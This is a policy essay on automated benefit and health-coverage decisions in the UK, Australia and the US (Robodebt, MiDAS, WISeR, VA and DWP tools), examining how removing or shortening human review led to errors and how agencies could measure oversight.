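HMRC expects to save less than the £350 million it promised over five years, and its proposals for closing the gap include searching a longer period for absences. The longer search period used in 2025 produced some of the worst cases, including those of families whose child was born after the supposed move abroad. This time HMRC has announced the idea in advance and promises to screen out absences that predate the claim. Testing the change on a small sample first would be a further sign that it has learned from those errors.

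### Robodebt: averaging instead of asking

Australia deliberately removed the staff check and did not restore it for more than three years. The main account is the 2023 report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes.

Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight, but the tax office knows only what an employer paid over a longer period, usually a year. When the tax office's figure disagreed with the welfare agency's, a compliance officer at the agency used to ask the person, and if necessary the employer, for payslips. Under the scheme that the public came to call Robodebt, the agency made the person do this work. From July 2016 an online system asked people to explain the discrepancy. If they didn't reply, or couldn't find payslips that might be several years old, the system divided the yearly income by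 26 and treated the result as their earnings in every fortnight.

Suppose a student earns A$13,000 between July and December, then loses the job and claims benefit from January to June, correctly reporting no income. Averaging assigns A$500 to every fortnight of the year, so the student appears to have left A$500 unreported in each of the 13 fortnights on benefit and receives a bill. Averaging is accurate only for people whose earnings never change, and few of them need benefits for part of a year.

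Once officers stopped gathering payslips, the agency went from about 20,000 of these reviews a year to as many as 20,000 a week. The computer used no confidence score and settled every case, however doubtful, which in the terms of the cost rule is a threshold of zero.

In December 2014, before the scheme began, a lawyer in the department responsible for welfare policy advised that averaging did not fit the law. The government approved the scheme as a budget measure the following year, relying on papers that the commission found misleading on this point. In early 2017 Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, warned senior managers that the system was raising debts people didn't owe. In 2018 an outside law firm also concluded that averaging did not fit the law, and the department left the firm's advice in draft.

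The public learned of the problem around December 2016, when people who had received bills over the holidays began comparing them online and newspapers reported their stories. From March 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that hears welfare appeals, set aside several debts because average income doesn't prove what someone earned in a particular fortnight. The department neither appealed nor changed its method. The tribunal didn't publish decisions at that level, so other claimants couldn't cite them, and the department could keep using the method despite losing individual cases.

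Legal aid lawyers brought test cases in Australia's Federal Court in 2019. That November, the government stopped raising debts based on averaging alone and, days later, conceded that such a debt was not valid. When the court approved a class action settlement in 2021, it estimated that the government had unlawfully demanded about A$1.76 billion from 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million of it. The government refunded the money and agreed to pay a further A$112 million, then another A$475 million in 2025.

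In early 2017, ministers defended the scheme by saying that about four in five letters led to a debt. But the system created a debt whenever someone failed to disprove the average, so this success rate included mistaken debts. An AI module trained on unchanged German tax returns would have the same weakness. Officials also argued that the agency had always averaged incomes. Officers had sometimes done so, but the commission did not accept that averaging had been a routine substitute for evidence.

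Before sending the first letter, the agency could have tested averaging on earlier debts that its officers had worked out from payslips. There were thousands of these, and recalculating a few hundred would have shown how often the two methods disagreed.

### MiDAS: fraud findings with and without staff

Michigan's unemployment agency went further and automated fraud accusations. It introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013 and cut about 400 jobs, roughly a third of its staff, around the same time. The software compared claims with employers' wage reports, sometimes spreading a quarter's wages evenly over all its weeks, including weeks the person had not worked. It then sent a short questionnaire, often to an online account the person had stopped using after finding a job. If no answer came within ten days, the system could issue a fraud finding without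 any official reading the file. The penalty was four times the overpayment plus interest, and the state could take it from wages and tax refunds.

Unlike Britain and Australia, Michigan later reviewed two kinds of decision separately. It re-examined the fraud findings made between October 2013 and August 2015 and published the full results in August 2017.

| Who made the fraud finding | Findings reviewed | Wrong | Number wrong (calculated) |
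|---|---|---|---|
| The computer alone | 40,195 | 85% | about 34,200 |
| The computer with some staff involvement | 22,589 | 44% | about 9,900 |

An earlier partial review of about 22,400 computer-only findings gave an error rate of 93%, which the press often quotes as the figure for the whole system.

The error rate in the table was about half as high when staff were involved. Staff may have helped, but the two groups contained different cases. The computer acted alone mainly when people hadn't replied, so it had no information from them that could correct the record. Staff also took part in nearly 10,000 wrong accusations of fraud, so their involvement was not a reliable safeguard. "Wrong" here means that the agency withdrew the finding of fraud. Some of these claimants may still have been overpaid through an honest mistake.

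The state received signs of trouble through appeals, which claimants usually won. Its Auditor General reported in 2016 that judges had upheld only a small minority of the appealed findings. Most people never appealed, because they missed the notice or the deadline. The problem became public in April 2015, 18 months after the system started, when claimants and a trade union sued in federal court. The agency stopped issuing computer-only findings that August.

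Michigan had presented the system as an efficient way to catch fraud, and the state's income from penalties rose steeply for a time. Once the errors were known, the state defended itself mainly in court. Its lawyers argued that the claimants had sued too late and could not claim damages from the state for a breach of its constitution. The Michigan Supreme Court rejected the second argument in July 2022, and the state agreed to a US$20 million settlement that autumn. It had already refunded about US$21 million.

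The agency had the information to count appeals each month by whether an official had taken part in the decision. That count would have shown the problem within the first year.

### How long each mistake lasted

| | UK Child Benefit | Robodebt | MiDAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff check removed | August 2025 (decided in May) | July 2016 | October 2013 |
| First internal signal | Pilot results for Northern Ireland, 2024 | Legal advice, December 2014 | Successful appeals, from about 2014 |
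| Public discovery | October 2025 | December 2016 | April 2015 |
| Time from removal to discovery | Under 3 months | 5 months | 18 months |
| Practice ended | October 2025 | November 2019 | August 2015 |
| Record that would have shown it sooner | Pilot errors by region, or payroll checks on the first 2,000 cases | Old payslip cases recalculated by averaging | Appeal results, with and without staff |

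The public found out soonest about mistakes that harmed people immediately. When HMRC stopped regular Child Benefit payments, parents noticed and phoned. In Michigan, many of the accused had left the benefit system and learned of the finding only when the state took their tax refund. The Australian bills concerned earnings from years earlier, so many people assumed at first that the government must be right.

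HMRC reversed its decision within days of the first press reports and Michigan within four months, while Australia continued for almost three years. HMRC's decision was the easiest to reverse because it was made at a workshop and no minister had promised Parliament savings from dropping the payroll check. The Australian government had put the savings from averaging into its budget, so admitting the error meant finding the money elsewhere.

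For the same reason, only the British case clearly counts as automation creep. Ministers approved Robodebt, and Michigan bought software meant to replace staff, but in Britain nobody with authority over the scheme decided that families should lose their money based on a flight record. Each of the three changes happened in a single step, so none is evidence of the gradual drift that Vaughan's account of the space shuttle predicts.

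In all three schemes, the errors affected people who had a reason to complain. When an agency drops a check against overpayment, the people it overpays have no such reason. Before HMRC had any reliable way to find families who had moved abroad, it estimated its losses from them at £10 million to £30 million a year, and no claimant had ever called to complain.

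## What officials, caseworkers and contracts show about pressure on review

HMRC told auditors that it dropped its payroll check because it lacked the staff to do it. Officials, employees and contracts at other agencies also reveal staff shortages, or money the agency could gain by checking differently. This evidence can explain why someone would want less or faster human review, but it can't prove that review has shrunk. Agencies usually answer such worries by saying that a person makes the decision. Outsiders could test that claim with the share of cases handled automatically, the minutes a person spends on each case or the override rate.

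### The price of a food-stamp error

The US federal government has historically paid for food stamps in full. According to Blake's *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift*, most states with a payment error rate of 6% or more will eventually pay 5%, 10% or 15% of the cost under President Trump's tax and spending law. WLRN's *Democratic lawmakers raise questions over state plans to use AI* (2026) reports that Florida's rate is 12.97% and that the state could face a $1 billion bill from October 2027.

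A bill of $1 billion at the 15% rate implies benefits of about $6.7 billion a year, so moving down one step would save Florida about $330 million. The state has budgeted $4 million for an AI vendor to look for errors, and gave officials until 1 September to choose the vendor. The purchase makes financial sense if it has better than about a one in 80 chance of moving the state down a step. That may be why states are buying software that seven Democratic members of Congress from Florida called "relatively unproven". Congress also let states with particularly high error rates put off the charge for up to two years, according to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Congressional Delay of SNAP Cost Shift Urgently Needed to Protect Food Assistance*, so some states with better records have less time to prepare.

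Unlike a backlog, which encourages an agency to check less, this penalty gives it a reason to check more. But the error rate covers only households that receive food stamps, so a wrong refusal doesn't raise it. A state can lower its rate by catching miscalculations, or by asking for so many documents that households with complicated incomes give up.

Michigan's error rate was nearly 10%, just below the level at which a state pays the highest share. In March 2026 David Knezek, chief operating officer of the state's health department, told state senators that the department had used an AI tool to do 17,500 pre-payment case reviews in three months, according to Michigan Public's *ACLU of Michigan questions use of AI in assessing SNAP payments* (2026). He said this was more than a person or a team could do in a year. In about 1,500 reviews, the tool had found over $150,000 in "potential payment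 errors", or about $100 per review.

Those figures don't show what people did with the tool's findings. At 7.5 minutes each, reviewing the 17,500 cases would take about 2,190 hours, or the work of four to five full-time staff for three months. Michigan could therefore have someone take at least a quick look at every case, and the staff hours spent on these reviews would show whether it does. The share of potential errors that staff confirmed would show whether the tool works well.

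The civil liberties group ACLU learned of the tool from Knezek's testimony and has asked for records, including evidence that the tool works on complicated applications and on applications from people who speak English as a second language. Its lawyer Phil Mayer worries about AI in benefit decisions where there are "incentives to deny the benefits in error".

In New York City, the software's role seems narrower. ArcaMax reports that, according to city official Scott French, AI looks for mismatches in calculations before someone processes the case. That would add a check without removing one, as long as the person processing the case still checks the arithmetic when the AI finds no mismatch.

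### Contractors who earn a share of the savings

Medicare, the US health insurance scheme for people who are 65 or over or have disabilities, used to pay for most treatment without approving it first. In January 2026 it began requiring approval for 13 kinds of service in six states, under a pilot called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction model (WISeR). The services include spinal injections for back pain and skin substitutes for wounds. Medicare's spending on skin substitutes was a real problem, having risen by nearly 700% in two years, according to CBS News' *Medicare's AI push snarls patients and doctors in errors and delays*.

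Six technology companies, one in each state, use AI to assess the requests. Medicare requires a licensed clinician to make the final determination, according to TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash*. Cohere Health, the contractor in Texas, says its technology is "never used to deny care but rather to automate approvals". *AI Gatekeepers in Medicare* quotes the statement in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter that campaigns against the pilot. If Cohere's statement is accurate, software can approve a request on its own but only a person can refuse one, as in Dana's agency.

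The WISeR contractors have a different financial incentive, however. They receive "a percentage of the savings associated with averted wasteful, inappropriate care", in the programme's words as quoted in Mondaq's *Medicare's New AI Payment Review Model*. Approving a claim automatically saves staff time for both Dana's agency and a WISeR contractor, but the contractor gives up the chance of a share of the savings from averted care.

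Suppose a procedure costs Medicare $1,000 and the contractor keeps 10% of the saving, so it earns $100 from each refusal. A clinician costs $120 an hour and takes 15 minutes to review a request, so each review costs $30. The contractor gains on average by sending a request to the clinician whenever the chance of refusal is above 30%. If the clinician takes five minutes, a review costs $10 and the threshold falls to 10%. These numbers are invented, and the calculation leaves out appeals, Medicare's supervision and the clinician's ethical concerns.

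By this arithmetic, the contractor sends more requests to a person as each review gets shorter. Its automated share would fall, which looks like stricter oversight, even as reviews became too short to catch the software's mistakes. For WISeR, the minutes clinicians spend on each refusal are therefore more informative than the automated share.

Federal and company officials in Texas estimated that 62% of requests were approved on the first attempt. If clinicians decide every refusal, they handle up to 38 of every 100 requests, fewer if some came back only because of missing paperwork. Cohere could support its statement by publishing the number of requests and the hours its clinicians worked.

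The best results so far concern how much care patients received. Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett, two health policy researchers, compared the six states with the rest of the country before and after the launch. HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026) reports that from January to June 2026, spinal injections fell by 15.0% and the other targeted services by 19.5%, relative to other states. The fall could come from refusals, delays or doctors who stopped asking for approval. Contractors paid from savings have no financial reason to find out whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary. Neprash called this the key question the researchers couldn't yet answer.

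Deadlines add pressure to process requests faster. The pilot's intended response time is 72 hours, but an executive at an Ohio urology group estimated that requests took two weeks. Medicare ordered Virtix Health, the contractor in Washington state, to submit a corrective plan after the company missed the required times, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *CMS Slaps Its Own A.I. Contractor in Controversial WISeR Program*. Virtix could catch up by hiring clinicians, approving more requests automatically or spending less time on each refusal, and a check on whether it met the deadline would not show which it had done.

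Fu reports in *Medicare AI program made them suffer in pain. Now they want answers* that doctors in Washington describe "blanket denials". The doctors see the refusals but not how the contractor reached them, so their accounts are better evidence of harm to patients than of hurried review. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued for records and has received about 1,800 pages, which show that Medicare sent at least four of the six contractors requests for information or corrective plans in the first three months. The foundation argues that human reviewers protect patients only if they have enough time and the authority to override the software.

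Abe Sutton, who runs the Medicare centre responsible for the pilot, says it "aims to reduce inappropriate care without delaying appropriate care". Medicare plans to add services and a "gold card" that exempts doctors with a good approval record. The exemption would cut pointless reviews and delays, but Medicare would need to check exempt doctors at random to know whether their requests stayed sound.

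### Deciding on a file that software has gathered

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) had about 600,000 pending benefit claims in July 2026, 80% of which were still waiting for evidence. At a House subcommittee hearing that month, VA's acting deputy chief information officer, Robert Orifici, said every disability claim was "decided by a trained VA employee, not by AI or automation". FedScoop's *VA’s AI use to fix disability claims backlog sparks concerns from Congress* covers the exchange that followed.

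Nikki Budzinski, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, said that VA had lost 2,700 claims examiners since January 2025 and punished examiners who missed production standards. She said the new tools often produce incorrect information that slows examiners down, and that some examiners feel more like an "unpaid software tester." An examiner who corrects the tool then falls behind on the quota, like the officer with 60 claims a day.

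Budzinski opposes the staff cuts and relayed examiners' complaints without giving figures. KSL's *As Veterans Affairs expands automation, it commits more errors on veterans' claims* reports that VA employees have made similar complaints to Congress and veterans' groups. The employees say that Automated Decision Support, which VA introduced in December 2021, often misses key details in documents and misinterprets medical nuances. Unhappy employees are more likely to complain than satisfied ones, so these complaints show that the problem exists but not how common it is.

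The KSL article, by a newsroom at Arizona State University, also reports that VA counted more than 66,000 errors in collecting evidence in fiscal 2021 and over 329,000 in fiscal 2026, and that the count rose every year in between. VA rejected most of the claims of one affected veteran, a former Marine named Randy Leger Diaz. His attorney asked for a higher-level review, VA admitted mistakes in gathering the medical evidence, and Leger eventually received compensation for some of the rejected claims.

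A person decides each claim, but using the file the department has gathered. If the software leaves out a hospital record, the examiner may decide sensibly on the remaining evidence and have nothing to override. VA's override rate would not include such errors even if VA published it.

VA says there is no evidence that the tool causes errors, and a senior official, Margarita Devlin, testified in April that accuracy was rising. Both sides' numbers could be right if VA's accuracy checks judge whether a decision fits the file, while appeals reveal what the file lacked. The total also reflects a surge in claims after Congress passed the PACT Act in 2022, but the share of decisions that reviewers sent back grew too, which extra volume alone wouldn't explain. VA could learn more by comparing claims of the same type, decided in the same month, with and without the tool.

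In April the VA inspector general reported that 8,000 automated pension and fiduciary decisions or letters left out findings in the claimant's favour and summarised the evidence incompletely. Orifici's assurance covered disability claims, so it does not apply to them.

VA's latest published list of its AI systems includes 215 "high-impact" uses, according to *VA uses hundreds of AI systems* (Oliverio, 2026). Many are presumably medical tools, so the total is a poor guide to AI use in benefit claims. But under memorandum M-25-21, "high-impact" means that the output is a principal basis for a decision, which is somewhat at odds with the idea that software only supports decisions.

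The subcommittee's Republican chairman, Tom Barrett, was more favourable to automation. He described it as a large part of the effort to reduce the claims backlog, according to *Technology Modernization Chairman Tom Barrett Pushes for Efficiency and Continued Modernization*, from the House Committee on Veterans' Affairs. He also said that veterans still had to track down their own files. Veterans who wait months for a decision would reasonably welcome software that finds their records sooner, provided it finds all of them.

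### The "untenable" remark

At a conference in October 2026, Rudolf Rojas, an official at the US Agriculture Department, which runs the food-stamp programme, spoke about staff cuts. He said that keeping a human in the loop was "untenable" because "we just don't have the resources anymore" (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*).

Rojas manages IT programmes and security and was talking about AI agents that do IT work, so the remark is not evidence that anyone plans to remove caseworkers from food-stamp cases. Rojas also set conditions, such as giving the agents minimal privileges and monitoring the network continuously. The remark does show an official citing a shortage of people, rather than the quality of the software, as the reason for reviewing less. At the same event, Ajay Phogat, an adviser at US Customs and Border Protection, argued for keeping people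 in the loop.

### Choosing which Universal Credit claims to review

The UK's DWP has a strong reason to review more claims. It overpaid 8.5% of Universal Credit spending in 2025-26, down from 9.7% the year before, according to the National Audit Office's *Report on Accounts* (2026). It wants to cut its overpayment rate across all benefits from 3.2% to 2.8% by 2028-29, which would be its lowest rate since 2003-04.

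Targeted Case Review staff do much of the work by re-examining existing claims. In 2022, DWP planned a team of 2,000 for it. In 2024-25, 20% of the reviewed claims were incorrect, below the 24% DWP expected, according to the National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025). DWP is now testing a machine-learning model to choose which claims to review. A spokesperson said that decisions on the chosen cases "will always be made by a DWP member of staff", according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews, Raising Concerns Over Transparency*.

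The assurance is probably accurate, but it covers only the claims the model selects. DWP gave a similar one for its older model for benefit advances, promising "always a human intervention and decision". Yet DWP also compares the delay for flagged requests with the delay for requests "that are approved automatically". Outsiders can't calculate the override rate because DWP withholds the number of flagged requests.

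The new model could make reviews fairer as well as cheaper. The Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group, says 21% of reviews find an error. At that rate, 100,000 reviews would find 21,000 incorrect claims and put 79,000 people with correct claims through the process. A model that doubled the success rate would find the same number of incorrect claims in 50,000 reviews, which would involve only 29,000 people with correct claims.

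The Fairness Lab says earlier DWP tools disproportionately flagged older people, disabled claimants and people from outside the UK. DWP keeps some of the model's criteria confidential, but it could publish success rates without revealing them. It already examines a random sample of Universal Credit claims each year to estimate fraud and error. Running the model on that sample would show how many of the incorrect claims it would have picked and how many it would have missed, in total and for each group the Fairness Lab mentions.

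DWP's figures on the advances model suggest that selection models can also disappoint. The model directly saved less than £5 million in three years, according to a letter published by UK Parliament. Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?* calls this the first public disclosure of figures on the model's impact. DWP says its wider controls prevented much more fraud.

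### Where the saved time goes

Officials who favour automation say it lets staff concentrate on the cases that need them. The clearest example is a DWP model that identifies child maintenance arrangements at risk of breaking down, so caseworkers can step in earlier. DWP estimates that the model keeps an extra 715 cases a month out of arrears and saves staff time equal to 49 full-time employees, according to the National Audit Office's *DWP is innovating to improve services for customers and value for taxpayers*. If these estimates are right, families benefit as well as staff.

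US states also want AI to reduce caseloads, according to Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026). Caseworkers will spend longer on hard cases only if managers keep enough staff. If software halves the number of cases reaching 100 officers and 50 officers leave, each remaining case gets no more time than before, even though the easy cases are gone and the rest need more. At VA, the automation effort overlapped with the loss of the 2,700 examiners, so some of the time it saved may only have made up for their departure.
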